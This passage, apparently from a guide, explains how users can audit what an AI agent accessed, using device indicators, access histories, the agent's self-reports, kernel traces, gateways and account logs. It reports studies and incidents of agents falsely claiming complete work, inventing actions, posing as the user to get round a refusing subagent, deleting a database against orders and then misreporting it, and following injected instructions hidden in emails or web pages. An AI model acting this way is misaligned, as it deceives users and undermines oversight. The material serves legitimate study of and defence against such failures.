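These tools may reveal little about how the agent read the clinic's bill in the earlier example. It could have used five routes. The mail connector and the webmail session both run in the cloud, so neither involves the Mac or the phone. Reading Mail's files on the disk lights no indicator, and macOS keeps no access history that would record it. A purple dot should appear while the agent records the Mac's screen, but reading the same text through the accessibility functions isn't screen recording and might not trigger the dot. The fifth route, reading notifications on her Android phone, also lights no indicator.

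Android's privacy indicators cover only the camera, microphone and location. The privacy dashboard also covers other permissions that apps request as they run, such as contacts and calendar. Notification access and the accessibility permission belong to a separate class of special permissions, and the dashboard doesn't normally show a timeline for them. When Muse took Signal messages from notifications in the Reuters test, a user watching the indicators would probably have seen nothing unusual.

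Windows privacy settings also lack a history of file access. Microsoft's *Use a screen reader and keyboard to navigate privacy settings in Windows* describes a list of recent activity for contacts, but only on-off switches for the file system. Users need lower-level tracing tools to record which program opened which file.

Even a recorded access gives little indication of how much data the agent read. An entry for Photos at 14:02 doesn't show whether the agent opened one picture or the whole library, or whether it uploaded anything. The domain list in App Privacy Report helps only slightly. An agent sends most of its work to its maker's servers, so the list would show that the agent contacted them, which the user already knew, but not what it sent.

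The histories can also list a program without showing what was acting through it. If a web page uses the microphone, the Mac lists the browser, and Mole, a maker of Mac software, advises users to search their open tabs for the page. As in the permission settings, an agent started from Terminal may appear as Terminal. On Android, an agent with the accessibility permission could open the camera app and press the shutter button. The system would correctly record that the camera app had used the camera, so to catch the agent, the user would have to remember whether she took a photo at that time.

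None of the histories records the purpose of an individual access, but some systems show a general reason that the developer wrote in advance. Android apps can supply an explanation of why they use the location, camera or microphone, according to Google's *Explain access to more sensitive information*. macOS shuts down an app that tries to use the camera or microphone without including such an explanation. The Eclectic Light Company's *Managing privacy-protected devices* recommends reading these explanations with Apparency, a free program that displays what an app declares about itself. Reading them can expose a careless or implausible request, but can't show why an agent turned on the microphone at a particular time.

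Someone misusing an agent could therefore get around the indicators without hacking them. Instructions hidden in an email could direct the agent to read files, notifications or connected accounts, and no dot would appear. An app could also record sound when the user already expects a dot, such as during a video call.

### Innocent reasons for an indicator

Voice assistants listen for their wake phrase all day, but on Android this listening shows no microphone dot. The compatibility rules exempt the service that detects the phrase, but limit the data it can receive and pass on. It can receive no more than 30 seconds of audio for each request from the hardware, and when it doesn't hear the phrase, it can pass on no more than five bits of data. When it does hear the phrase, the system has to show the dot, so a television programme can trigger the dot by accident if someone says something similar.

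Only built-in software can provide this service, so an agent the user installed doesn't get the exemption. If it listens for its own wake phrase, it has to use the microphone like any other app, and the dot should stay on the whole time, which would look alarming but be normal for such a feature. The rules also exempt a few built-in components with special roles, so a missing dot is less informative about the phone maker's own software than about an app from the store.

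The microphone or camera indicator will stay on if the user forgets to end a call or leaves a meeting open in a browser tab. On a Mac, FaceTime, Zoom and Microsoft Teams can cause the purple dot, according to BGR's *What That Purple Dot On Your MacBook Screen Is Trying To Tell*, and so can screenshot tools, according to Creative Techs.

The indicator can also be wrong. GrapheneOS's *Android 15 QPR2 / Android 16 Beta microphone indicator persistence bug* describes a fault in which the microphone indicator sometimes stayed on because the operating system had failed to register that an app had stopped using the microphone. GrapheneOS, which develops a privacy-focused version of Android, confirmed the fault in the standard software on Google's Pixel phones.

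Access histories also contain entries that users may not expect. Apple's own apps regularly use the contacts list, for example to show the user's profile picture in Podcasts or to name people in Photos. Apple says the names and pictures stay on the device in these cases. A user who opens App Privacy Report for the first time while worried about her agent may find such entries before any from the agent.

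### Whether people notice and understand the signals

*Somebody's Watching Me* (Portnoff, Lee and colleagues, 2015) tested whether people notice the light beside a laptop's webcam. Among participants working on the computer, 45% noticed it, compared with only 5% when participants sat in front of the computer but worked on paper. In a second experiment, the researchers added symbols on the screen, and the figures rose to 93% for computer work and 59% for paper work.

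The wired light is thus hard to fake, but users miss it more easily than a large sign on the screen, which is easier to fake. People often give an agent a task so that they can do something else, so the paper condition is the closer comparison, though someone who has left the room will notice neither the light nor the sign.

Sound did not work much better in an early phone experiment. In *Aware* (2016), a malicious app took a photo while participants, most of them students, were browsing the web. Only 18% correctly noticed the shutter sound, although more than half had said they knew that apps could use the camera at any time without asking again.

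There is less research on today's indicator dots. In *I'm trying not to get hacked*, Johnson, Mutlu and colleagues (2026) studied seven adults with intellectual and developmental disabilities, five with a primary diagnosis of Down syndrome. The participants used a weather app on a phone while the researchers recorded the screen and sound in the background to make the indicators appear. Afterwards, the researchers showed them printed pictures of the indicators and asked what they meant. Five participants used the clock next to the screen-recording indicator to interpret it. Four connected the microphone indicator with the Wi-Fi or battery symbol. One guessed that the orange dot was about charging, because orange meant a low battery on his own devices.

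Seven people are too few to show how common these mistakes are. The study also had no comparison group, the participants knew it was about security, and the phones ran iOS 15 or Android 13. Still, the mistakes are understandable, and other people may well make them too, because the dot is tiny, has no label and sits among symbols that mean something else.

People do better with the histories, at least when a researcher asks them to look. For *Transparency or Information Overload*, Wu, Hu and colleagues (2025) interviewed 20 iPhone users who had turned on App Privacy Report at least a week earlier. One participant's report lacked the section on data and sensors, so the record itself can fail. Eighteen of the other 19 understood without help that the section showed which apps had used which data or sensors, and when. Seventeen found at least one access they had not expected.

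Most of those surprises were probably harmless. Fourteen people were puzzled that Apple's Health app used their contacts, and none could guess why. Wu and colleagues think the app probably used them for a feature that reaches emergency contacts. The report correctly showed the access but not its purpose, so participants couldn't tell whether it was useful or intrusive. Half of the participants said they would change permissions in response, though iOS doesn't let users withdraw every permission from Apple's built-in apps.

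The network sections confused or surprised all 20 participants. The 16 reports that participants exported for the researchers contained an average of 1,763 different domains, many of whose functions were unclear from their names. One participant called them "mumbo jumbo". A user looking for a single suspicious upload by her agent would have to search a list this long.

*A Big Step Forward* (2025), another study of App Privacy Report, also found that such notices list types of data but give little information about why apps use them. It makes the same criticism of Android's dashboard and proposes inferring the purpose of an access from the system functions that the app uses. This could work well for an ordinary app, such as a weather app, which has few reasons to ask for a location. It would be harder for an agent, which may read the same calendar for a different reason each time.

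Few people seem to check regularly. In *PrivacyAssist* (2026), a test of a tool that warns Android users about apps, 44.2% of participants said they were concerned about the collection of sensitive data, but only 19.2% regularly checked app permissions. None of these newer studies measured how many people notice a phone's indicator dots without prompting. The best figures on noticing still come from research on laptop lights and a shutter sound, and are about ten years old.

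### What each signal proves

The table assumes that nobody has compromised the operating system.

| What the user saw | What it proves | What it leaves open |
|---|---|---|
| A wired camera light was on | The camera was running | Which app used it, and whether it kept or sent any pictures |
| A wired camera light stayed off while she watched it | That camera did not run in that time | Other cameras, and any time when she was not watching |
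| An orange or green dot on a phone | Usually, that an app was using the microphone or camera or had just stopped | Which app, until she opens the details; a fault can also keep the dot on |
| A purple dot on a Mac | An app was recording the screen or system audio | What was visible, and what the app kept |
| The agent's app named beside a sensor | The app used that sensor | Whether she or the agent started it, and why |
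| A browser or Terminal named beside a sensor | Something used the sensor through that program | Which web page, extension or agent it was |
| An entry for the agent's app at 04:00 | The app used that type of data at that time | The task, the amount of data and any later use in the cloud |
| A domain listed under the agent's app | The app, or content inside it, contacted that domain | What it sent |
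| No entry for the agent's app | On a phone, no recorded use of the listed data types in the period, if the history was on; on Windows, very little | Most file reads, notifications, text on the screen, cloud connectors and access through other apps |

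## Asking the agent what it did, and how far to believe it

The quickest way to find out what an agent did is to ask it. The answer comes in ordinary language and can cover things the operating system doesn't record, such as mail the agent read through a cloud connector. The agent can also explain how each access relates to the task. But its account is often incomplete and sometimes false, even when it had the facts available while writing.

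### How a model produces an account of its actions

A model has no private record of its past actions. Everything it writes, including answers about itself, comes from its training and from the text that the harness gives it at that moment, which is called the context. *MCAIR* (2026), a study of agents that falsely report success, describes each step of an agent's work as

(r, a) = LLM(C)

Here C is the context, which consists of the user's instruction and the history so far. The model uses C to generate its reasoning, r, and its next action, a. The result of each action becomes part of the history, so the context grows as the agent works.

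When a user asks which files the agent opened, the question becomes part of the model's context, and the model generates an answer as it generates any other text. If the earlier tool calls are still in the context, the model can copy the file names from them. If they aren't, it can still write a convincing list of files an agent would probably have opened for such a task.

Several kinds of activity may be missing from the agent's context. A long task can outgrow the context, and the harness then cuts the early part or replaces it with a summary, which might keep "searched the mailbox for invoices" but lose the names of the messages. A background task may have run in a separate session. An agent may also hand work to subagents, other instances of a model, and see only what they report back. *Quantifying Overclaiming Propensity in Frontier LLM Agents* (Smyth, Mantilla-Ramos and colleagues,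 2026) reports that Anthropic has acknowledged that its model Opus 5 can pass on subagents' claims without verifying them. The harness can also do things the model didn't request, such as loading saved memories or indexing a folder.

Suppose the woman in the invoice example opens a new conversation a week later and asks how the agent knows she is a patient at the clinic. The harness loads the note from memory but not the session in which the agent read the bill. The model has the fact without its source, so it may give a plausible but false answer, such as "you mentioned it earlier." Any agent's explanation of how it learned something can go wrong in this way, including the disputed one that Muse gave about a user's messages.

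Some agents have a tool for searching their own action log or past conversations. The agent can use it to answer from records, so it is worth asking for a search. The model still chooses what to search for and what to include in its answer.

### Pressures on the account

Developers train models by rewarding the outputs that graders rate highly. If a grader sees only the final answer, a report that admits half the work is unfinished may score lower than one that claims success. Smyth and colleagues suggest two ways this could produce false reports. In specification gaming, the model learns to make the work look complete because the grader can't tell whether it is. In goal misgeneralisation, the training tasks are easy enough that the model always does the work it reports. Training then never separates doing the work from claiming to have done it, and the difference appears only when a real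 task is long and tedious.

They did not test either explanation, but the first has some support. They note that OpenAI blamed its o3 model's false claims about its own actions on graders that rewarded attempts that looked successful.

The company that runs the agent can also influence its answers through the system prompt, a set of standing instructions that users usually can't read. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, which are the same model with different safeguards, reports that Mythos 5.1 is less honest under pressure than recent Claude models. When it judges the harm to be low, it more often follows instructions in the system prompt to assert something it knows to be false.

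An attacker can have a similar influence through a document or an email. The text of an email enters the same context as the user's question, so an attacker could hide an instruction in it to forward a file and leave that step out of the summary. The attacker could also plant text that looks like a record of completed steps, which the model might repeat as its own history. Developers train models to ignore instructions in outside material, but this doesn't always work.

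### Errors, deception and stated reasoning

A false report may be an error or a deception, and a user can seldom tell which from the report alone. *MCAIR* therefore defines its subject as a mismatch between the final report and the recorded steps, and does not treat the mismatch as evidence of intent to deceive. A user can also start by looking for mismatches without judging intent, because if the agent read her medical bill without telling her, that matters whatever the cause. The cause matters when she decides whether to keep using the agent. Giving the agent better access to its records might fix an error, but a deceptive agent could misuse those records too.

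Anthropic found rare examples of both kinds while monitoring the use of Fable 5.1 inside the company. In one, the model was counting consecutive alerts that got no human response. It reset the counter, and its stated reason was that a user had told it "well done Claude!" No such message existed and the model had made up the user's name, which looks like a hallucination.

Another case looks more deliberate. A subagent refused to post a code review without direct orders from the user. Fable 5.1 started a new subagent, posed as the user in its instructions, and said that the user had written the review, although the user had typed only "post". In its reasoning, Fable 5.1 noted that the new subagent might treat this as the user's instruction. An automatic check blocked the command. Anthropic says this kind of workaround occurs in less than 0.01% of monitored completions.

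The second case is easier to interpret because the model wrote down its plan. Halstead and Westover make the same point about o3-mini, an older OpenAI model. When a model claims to have done something beyond its abilities, it could be hallucinating, trying to please or deliberately deceiving the user. They found that o3-mini's reasoning text often showed intentional deception on certain difficult requests, such as carrying out an algorithm exactly as written.

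Reasoning that shows nothing wrong is much weaker evidence, because a model can leave out what influenced it. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 was among the best models it had tested at controlling the contents of its own reasoning, and took this as weak evidence that the model may be harder to monitor.

Anthropic measured such omissions in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The researchers added hints to multiple-choice questions. In the cases where a model changed its answer to match the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only 25% of the time, and DeepSeek R1 39%. Both models are old now, but the problem applies to agents too. A hidden sentence in an email could lead an agent to open the clinic's bill, while its reasoning mentioned only the search for an invoice.

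### How often reports are wrong

*DMAIC-Bench*, published in October 2026, tests whether agents doing analytical tasks recognise invalid evidence and stop relying on it. In a blinded audit, experts examined 60 decisions by 11 agents, including 40 where the agent should have stopped and 20 where it was right to continue. They estimated that 47% of the reports (interval 31% to 61%) acted on invalid evidence where the agent should have stopped. In 32 of the sampled cases, the agent had already gone wrong in its calculations. Seventeen of those reports drew forbidden conclusions or recommended disqualified actions, while the other 15 left out the invalid result or used an acceptable substitute. Omitting the invalid result protects readers who rely on the conclusion, but it can also hide the mistake from readers checking what the agent did.

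The most direct comparison of agents' reports with logs is OverclaimBench, a set of tests by Smyth and colleagues. They asked 12 models to review collections of files for tasks such as planning a software team's work, checking mathematical proofs or looking for security faults. The files fitted into each model's context, and the prompts asked the agents to explain how they had scoped the review. Nobody told the agents to lie or tampered with their tools.

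The researchers recorded every tool call and counted a file as touched if the results included at least one line found only in that file. Another model, Claude Opus 4.8, then compared this measurement with the agent's report. Agents left at least one file untouched in 67.9% of the 1,140 runs. In those runs, 52.8% of the reports falsely stated that the review was complete, 27.5% didn't mention the gap, and 19.6% disclosed it.

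The table shows some of the models, each with 100 runs.

| Model | Touched every file | Admitted the gap | Did not mention it | Falsely claimed a complete review |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5 | 47% | 13% | 1% | 39% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 39% | 25% | 0% | 36% |
| GPT-5.6-sol | 41% | 3% | 22% | 34% |
| GPT-5.6-luna | 22% | 3% | 31% | 44% |
| Grok-4.6 | 18% | 20% | 54% | 8% |
| Qwen3.8-27B | 43% | 10% | 5% | 42% |

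Grok-4.6 seldom made false claims but often didn't mention what it had skipped, which is harder for a user to notice. Runs that falsely claimed a complete review missed 58.2% of the defects the researchers had planted in the files, compared with 32.4% for runs that touched every file.

These rates probably don't apply to short household tasks. Smyth and colleagues made the scenarios demanding, partly because simpler ones did not reliably produce the behaviour. They tested coding agents, not consumer agents such as Muse. They also developed the scenarios mainly against Claude Opus, which may have biased the results against Anthropic's models.

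Other tests found much lower rates. Anthropic used an automatic classifier to flag training episodes in which a model's final report contradicted what it had done. In environments that several models shared, it flagged 0.59% of episodes for Opus 4.6 and 0.18% for Mythos 5.1. Digital Applied (2026), a digital agency that reviewed Anthropic's June system card, describes a test in which models summarised a coding session with failing tests and missing features. Sonnet 4.6 wrote dishonest summaries 65.2% of the time, and Fable 5 did so 4.6% of the time.

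Fable 5 has three very different scores: 0.20% across its training, 4.6% for the coding summaries and 39% of all runs in OverclaimBench. Much of the difference comes from the methods, since Anthropic's classifier deliberately flags only clear-cut cases across a wide range of tasks. The type of task probably matters too, because a failed test leaves an error message in the agent's context, while an unopened file leaves nothing. If so, users should be more suspicious of claims of thoroughness, such as "I checked all your messages", than of reports about a step that failed.

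Models may also behave differently in tests than in ordinary use. In 43% of the transcripts from Anthropic's behavioural audit of Mythos 5.2, internal signals suggested that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this affected a real choice. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) objects that Anthropic gives little or no estimate of how this changes the model's behaviour, so nobody can tell whether the honesty scores are too high or too low.

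Smyth and colleagues cite a study of 20,574 real-world coding-agent sessions by Tang and colleagues (2026), in which inaccurate self-reports made up 22.58% of the episodes of misaligned behaviour. This percentage doesn't show how often agents give inaccurate reports across all sessions, because it is a share of the misaligned episodes only.

In 2025, Transluce, a non-profit research lab, found that a pre-release version of o3 often claimed to have taken actions it had not taken. In one conversation it claimed to have run code on a 2021 MacBook Pro, which it could not do. When users challenged such claims, it often made up more details to defend them. Transluce suggested that this happened partly because the model's earlier reasoning was removed from its context, so users were asking about text it no longer had access to.

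In July 2025 an agent from the software company Replit deleted a live database belonging to the entrepreneur Jason Lemkin, who had told it to make no changes. It then told him a rollback could not restore the data, but he tried one and it worked.

### Scoring a report against a log

Suppose an agent's log holds 40 file reads. The user asks which files it read, and the agent names 12, of which 10 appear in the log. This gives two scores:

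- Accuracy: 10 ÷ 12 = 83% of what the agent reported is true.
- Coverage: 10 ÷ 40 = 25% of what happened is in the report.

A user who checked only the files the agent named would find the report mostly correct but would never learn of the 30 files it left out. Statisticians call the share of the report that is correct its precision, and the share of the agent's actions that the report includes its recall.

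Before calculating the scores, she has to decide which period to cover and whether reading the same file three times counts as one access or three. She then matches the entries by name and, where possible, by time. Each unmatched entry needs a different follow-up.

| Where the access appears | Possible explanations | What to do next |
|---|---|---|
| Report and log | The access happened | Check whether the task needed it |
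| Report only | The agent invented it or got the name wrong, or it used a route that this log doesn't cover | Look in the records of the other routes |
| Log only | The agent left it out or could no longer see it, or the harness did it | Check what the file contains, then ask about it |

The scores are only as reliable as the log. If the agent did read the two unmatched files in a browser that the log doesn't cover, accuracy rises to 100% and coverage to 12 ÷ 42, or 29%. If it also read ten other files in the browser without reporting them, coverage falls to 12 ÷ 52, or 23%.

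The scores also give every file equal weight. If the woman's agent named five of the six messages it opened, it would have 100% accuracy and 83% coverage, but the missing message might be the clinic's bill. She should read the list of omissions as well as the percentage.

Vague statements are hard to score. "I looked through your Documents folder" might cover all 40 reads without telling her anything useful. A log entry showing that the agent opened a contract also doesn't prove that it read the contract to the end. In 17.8% of the OverclaimBench runs where an agent accessed every file, it read less than half of the lines. A log that records how much text each call returned can help her check claims about how much the agent read.

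### Self-reports that deserve more trust

Even in OverclaimBench, 45% of reports were not misleading about coverage, because the agent had either touched every file or admitted that it hadn't. Agents were also fairly good at reporting what they found. They reported a planted defect 83.2% of the time when they had read all the evidence for it, but only 1.8% when they had not. An agent's claim that a message contains a particular sentence is easy to check and will often be right, but its claim that no other message contains it is much less reliable.

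*Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* (2025) describes OpenAI's attempt to make models more candid. The model completes its task, then writes a separate account of whether it followed its instructions. A grader rewards this account only for honesty, and the account's score doesn't affect the reward for the original answer, so admitting a fault doesn't lower that reward.

OpenAI trained a version of GPT-5 Thinking in this way. In tests designed to provoke bad behaviour, the model broke its instructions and then failed to confess in 4.4% of cases on average. That figure depends partly on how often the model misbehaved, so it doesn't show how likely the model is to confess after misbehaving. A model that misbehaved in 10% of cases and failed to confess in 44% of those would have the same score. The training also can't help a model confess to actions it has no information about, such as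 those of another instance.

One critic of *Training LLMs for Honesty via Confessions* argues that the word "confession" assumes the model knows the truth and hides it, and that without this assumption the model is merely "generating a second, contradictory string". This is a fair objection to treating a confession as proof of guilt or remorse. But if the confession contradicts the agent's earlier account, the user can still use the contradiction to decide what to check, whatever the model knows.

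An agent that is honest in one situation may not be honest in another. Smyth and colleagues report that OpenAI reduced o3's false claims by training it on impossible tasks and rewarding it for admitting failure. Yet the later GPT-5.6 models still claimed a complete review in 48.4% of their incomplete runs. Unlike the training tasks, the tasks in those runs were possible.

When the researchers required six models to use subagents, more runs touched every file. But the models still failed to disclose the gap in 83% to 100% of their incomplete reviews, depending on the model.

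Another approach is to make the agent cite a log entry for every claim. Smyth and colleagues mention LEDGER, a 2026 system by Kim, Miao and Liu that links an agent's claims to the evidence for them. If each claim cites a log entry, ordinary software can check whether that entry exists and names the same file as the claim. This check would catch the two unsupported files in the example above. To catch the 30 omissions, the software also has to list every log entry that the report doesn't cite.

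Checking whether an entry supports a more complicated claim is harder. In *DMAIC-Bench*, three AI models judging the reports agreed only moderately with the experts, and they disagreed with one another about the reports that relied on invalid evidence. A user who asks a second AI model to check the first should still look at the entries herself when the answer matters.

### How to question an agent

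The user should ask soon, in the conversation where the agent did the work, because the tool calls may still be in its context. She should note the time and tell the agent to answer first without opening anything. Otherwise it may reread the files and add new entries to the records she wants to examine. If the agent can search its action log, she can then ask it to do so and compare the two answers.

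The user should ask for details that someone could check elsewhere. "List every message you opened yesterday between two and three o'clock, with the sender, subject, time and tool you used" is a better request than "Did you look at anything private?", which the agent can answer by simply reassuring her. She should also ask what the agent skipped, what it can no longer see, and whether any background task or subagent took part. Anthropic's *Prompting Claude Fable 5.2* says that the model sometimes stops early and lists what it has yet to do. That can be annoying, but admitting that work remains is more useful than falsely claiming to have finished.

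She should ask the agent to list what it did before she shows it any evidence. She can then judge its reliability partly by whether the list includes the clinic's bill, which she knows it opened. If she starts by writing "I can see that you opened the clinic's bill", the agent can repeat the fact and make up a suitable reason for it. She should save the list before going on, since the agent may change its account once it learns what she knows.

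Asking the same question again in a new conversation can expose contradictions. Matching answers are only weak evidence that the agent's account is accurate, because it may have relied on the same saved note or lacked the same context both times.

The user should treat the agent's reply as a lead to check. If the agent says it opened a message she didn't expect, she can look for that access in the mail provider's records. If it denies opening the bill, she should check the same records, because the denial could be wrong. She should also check an admission, because models often try to agree with the user, and an agent that she accuses of reading her bank statements may apologise for something it never did.

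## Collecting records the agent does not write

Besides the access histories built into phones and computers, users can get independent records from an activity trace on their computer, a gateway between the agent and its tools, the network, and the services where they have accounts. The most detailed records exist only if someone turned on recording beforehand. In *Muse privacy and trust*, Reece (2026) discusses a dispute over whether Muse had read a user's messages and remarks on how hard it is to work out afterward what went wrong.

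### Tracing files and processes on a computer

A program must send a request to the kernel, the core of the operating system, to open a file or start another program. A tracing tool can record each request with the time, the program and the file path. *Ring-0 by Default* (2026) contrasts the kernel's audit trail with an agent's transcript, which the agent's software writes to files that the agent's tools can modify.

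Process Monitor, a free Microsoft program, traces file activity on Windows. Macs come with two command-line tools that do this, fs_usage and eslogger, which need administrator rights. Phones have no comparable tools for ordinary users. The main difficulty with tracing is volume, since a computer can produce hundreds of thousands of events in a few minutes, nearly all of them from other programs. The user should start the trace before giving the agent its task, then filter the results to show only the agent and any programs it started.

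If the clinic's bill was a file on the woman's Mac, a trace would show that the agent opened it. The trace would not show a message the agent fetched through a cloud connector, and it would probably miss text the agent took from the screen. An agent with administrator rights might also be able to stop the trace.

### Connecting a trace to the model's activity

A trace doesn't include the user's request or the model's response, so harmless and harmful file reads look alike. AgentSight, an open-source research system for Linux, tries to supply this missing context (Zheng, Yu and colleagues, *AgentSight*, 2025). It uses eBPF, a technique for running small, safety-checked programs inside the kernel. It captures the agent's messages to the model just before the computer encrypts them, and the replies just after decryption. At the same time, it records the files, programs and network connections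 the agent uses.

AgentSight then looks for links between the two streams. It checks whether the agent started the program that produced an event, whether the event came within 100 to 500 milliseconds of a model response, and whether a file name or command in the response also appears in the event. A second AI model reads the combined trace and looks for suspicious sequences.

In one test, the researchers told a coding agent to download and build a software project. The project's instructions led to a web page with a hidden prompt, which made the agent send an outside server a file listing the computer's user accounts. AgentSight reduced 521 events to 37, and the second model flagged the agent's actions as not fitting its task.

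Monitoring with AgentSight slowed three coding jobs by 0.4% to 4.9%, with an average of 2.9%. The researchers ran each job only three times with it and three times without it, so the exact figures are uncertain, but the slowdown is clearly small.

This method can miss actions that an agent schedules for later. *AgentLoupe* (Bao, Liu et al., 2026) gives the example of an agent that writes a malicious script and schedules it to run every hour. The computer's scheduler starts the script long after the model's response and outside the group of programs that AgentSight follows. The paper's system, also called AgentLoupe, labels every file the agent writes and passes the label to any program that later opens the file. In the paper's test, the label linked the script's network connection to the conversation in which the agent had written the script.

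AgentLoupe slowed three jobs by 4.5%, 7.7% and 8.0%, while AgentSight slowed the same jobs by between 1.7% and 4.5%. Bao and colleagues tested only two attacks and have not measured how often the labels connect unrelated events or miss real connections.

*Agent-Warden* (Cui, Gu and colleagues, 2026) tracks files and programs in a similar way but doesn't capture the model's messages. Its record therefore contains less private text, but it can't show what the model was asked to do. The record revealed a chain of events, passing through a file, that the agent software's own trace had missed. The overhead was 0.2% to 3.5%. The system relies on a trustworthy kernel, so its record would be unreliable if an attacker had taken over the whole computer.

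None of these systems is practical for most households. They run on Linux, require technical skill and record only the machine they are installed on. Only Meta could install one on the cloud computer where Muse works.

### Microsoft's requirements for agents on Windows

Microsoft's principles for agents include logging. Microsoft's *Experimental Agentic Features* says that agents must be able to produce logs of their activities and that Windows "should be able to verify these actions with a tamper-evident audit log". The company's *Securing AI agents on Windows* (2025) makes its principles a condition for using the new agent features in Windows. But "should" describes a goal and doesn't prove that such a log already covers everything an agent does.

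In Copilot Actions, an agent feature for Windows 11, the agent works under its own standard account, according to Microsoft. When the agent opens a file, Windows can record that account instead of the user's. The feature is off unless the user turns on "Experimental agentic features" in Settings. An ordinary desktop program that doesn't use the feature normally runs under the user's account, so its actions are harder to distinguish from the user's.

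Organisations get better records than households. Microsoft says IT administrators can use their usual event-log tools to observe what agents do under these accounts. Scalzi (2026) explains in *Security Monitoring of AI Agents in Microsoft Defender XDR* that each managed agent also gets its own identity, with named owners and a log of its sign-ins. These features may require an extra licence. The security team normally reads the logs, so an employee would have to ask for them.

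### A gateway for tool calls

A gateway is a program that every tool call must pass through on its way to a mailbox, browser or file system. It can record the call and its result, check the call against the user's rules, and refuse it. In *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents*, Surapani, Kakitapelli and colleagues (2026) argue for checking authority at each call instead of relying on a broad permission granted at the start. They point out that the user who requests a task, the model that chooses an action, the software that holds the password or token, and the service that receives the request may all be separate. A gateway can record in a single entry how they relate.

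The record is complete only if the agent cannot bypass the gateway. Even then, one permitted call can lead to many accesses that the gateway does not record. If the agent asks to run a script, the gateway records one call, but the script may open fifty files. A file trace would record those files.

*Agent libOS* (2026) describes a research system that works like a gateway built into the agent's software. The system links each model call to the resulting tool call, the decision to allow it, any human approval and the resource involved. It also flags missing evidence, which ordinary logs rarely do.

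A technically skilled user can put a gateway in front of an agent that runs on her own computer, such as OpenClaw, but she can't insert one into Muse or a dot. If the agent's maker runs the gateway, its record is independent of the model but not of the company.

### Network records

A home router or a filtering program such as the free Pi-hole can log which internet domains each device looks up. A firewall on the computer can also record which app sent data and how much. Setting up one of these tools may take an evening, and anyone who can open the domain log can see the whole household's browsing habits.

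Encryption hides the content of network traffic, so network records are best for detecting data transfers of unusual size or at unusual times. If an agent's app uploads two gigabytes overnight when its only task was to check a calendar, the user has good reason to investigate. Some tools can decrypt the traffic, but many apps don't work with them, and the log may contain passwords. A home network also can't record traffic between Meta's cloud and a mail provider.

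### Activity logs in online accounts

Online services usually keep better records of what an agent changes than of what it reads. A shop records orders, returns and messages to sellers, and a payment service records the amount, time and recipient of each payment. The user can see most of these records for free.

Mail accounts are less helpful for finding out what an agent read. Gmail shows the time, approximate location and type of recent access, such as a browser or an authorised app, but not which messages an app opened. A personal Microsoft account shows recent sign-ins. Microsoft's audit log for organisations can record access to individual messages, but an administrator has to retrieve it. The woman with the clinic's bill can compare individual messages only if her provider keeps such a log and she can obtain it.

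A record that a message or page was opened doesn't prove that the model read it. *EnvOS* (2026), a study of how to audit agents that use computers, distinguishes between the server sending a page, the agent's software delivering it to the model, and the model taking it into account. A server's log proves only the first.

| Source | What it captures | Who can read it | Effort for an ordinary user | Cost |
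|---|---|---|---|---|
| File and process trace | Files opened and programs started on one computer | The computer's administrator | High; she has to start it in advance and filter it | Free tools |
| Gateway | Tool calls, results and approvals | Whoever runs it | Very high, and impossible for most cloud agents | Free software or a business product |
| Network log | Domains, times and sometimes amounts of data | Whoever controls the router or monitoring program | Moderate | Free to modest |
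| Mail account log | Sign-ins and connected apps; individual messages in some business accounts | The user, or an administrator for the detailed log | Low for sign-ins | Free, or part of a business subscription |
| Shopping and payment history | Orders, messages, charges and transfers | The account holder | Low | Free |

### What each entry needs

An entry such as "mail accessed, 14:02" is too vague to investigate. The table shows what a useful action log records for each access, with an example in which the woman asks her agent to pay the plumber.

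| Field | What to record | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Task | An identifier and the user's own words | 318, "Pay the plumber's invoice" |
| Agent | The agent, and any subagent or background task that acted | Main agent |
| Permission used | The connector, session or system permission | Mail connector, read-only |
| Input | The exact request to the tool | Open message 5521 |
| Result | Success or failure, and what came back | One message with one attachment |
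| Approval | Who approved the action, when, and what she saw | No new approval; she allowed reading on 3 June |
| Time | The start and end, with the time zone | 14:02:11 to 14:02:12 UTC |

The approval field should distinguish a standing permission from consent to a particular action. "Allowed" could mean that the user read a message and approved it, or that they ticked a box months ago. The log should also include failed and blocked attempts, because the user would want to know why an agent tried to open a bank statement even if it failed.

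### Full content, redaction or hashes

A log with complete inputs and results is the easiest to investigate but also the most sensitive. For example, the prompts that AgentSight captures can include emails and files that the agent has passed to the model. The log may also include messages from the user's friends without their knowledge.

Redaction removes sensitive parts of a log, such as account numbers, and leaves the rest readable. Automatic filters can miss sensitive details, and an email's sender and subject alone may reveal an illness. Redaction can also destroy evidence. If a filter removes a paragraph that contained a hidden instruction, nobody can tell from the log why the agent changed what it was doing.

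A hash is a short code that a program calculates from a piece of content. The same content always gives the same code, and even a small change produces a different one. If the log holds the hash of the clinic's bill, the woman can calculate the hash of her own copy and confirm that the agent opened exactly that file. Someone who steals the log can't read the bill from its hash.

A plain hash can reveal short or predictable content. A six-digit sign-in code has only a million possible values, so a thief could hash them all in seconds and see which one matched. A keyed hash prevents this by adding a secret to the calculation, as long as the secret is stored separately from the hashes.

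Checking a hash also requires the original content. The user can check the hash of an email that is still in her mailbox, but if a web page has since changed, its hash will not show what the page contained. A reasonable compromise for a private user is to keep the fields above and keyed hashes for several months, and encrypted full content for a few weeks. If something looks wrong, she should save the full content before the software deletes it. Hashes can also help expose later changes to the log itself.

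### One errand in four records

Suppose the woman runs an open-source agent on her Mac. Its tool calls go through a gateway, and a file trace is running. Her mailbox is a business account with a detailed log that she can read. She tells the agent to pay the plumber's £180 invoice, and the gateway gives the task the identifier 318. The agent puts this number in the payment reference.

| Time | Gateway | Mail provider | File trace | Payment account |
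|---|---|---|---|---|
| 14:02:11 | Task 318: open the invoice message | Connected app opened the message | – | – |
| 14:02:15 | Task 318: save the attachment | Connected app downloaded the attachment | Agent created invoice.pdf | – |
| 14:02:31 | Task 318: run a script to find the amount due | – | Script opened invoice.pdf | – |
| 14:02:32 | – | – | Script opened tax-return.pdf | – |
| 14:03:12 | Task 318: user approved £180 to the plumber | – | – | – |
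| 14:03:21 | Task 318: payment sent | – | – | £180 to the plumber, reference 318 |

The task identifier connects the gateway to the payment. The mail log and the file trace don't contain it, so she has to match them by time. That works here because the entries agree to the second and she wasn't using her mail then. In practice, she should first convert all times to one time zone and allow for small differences between clocks.

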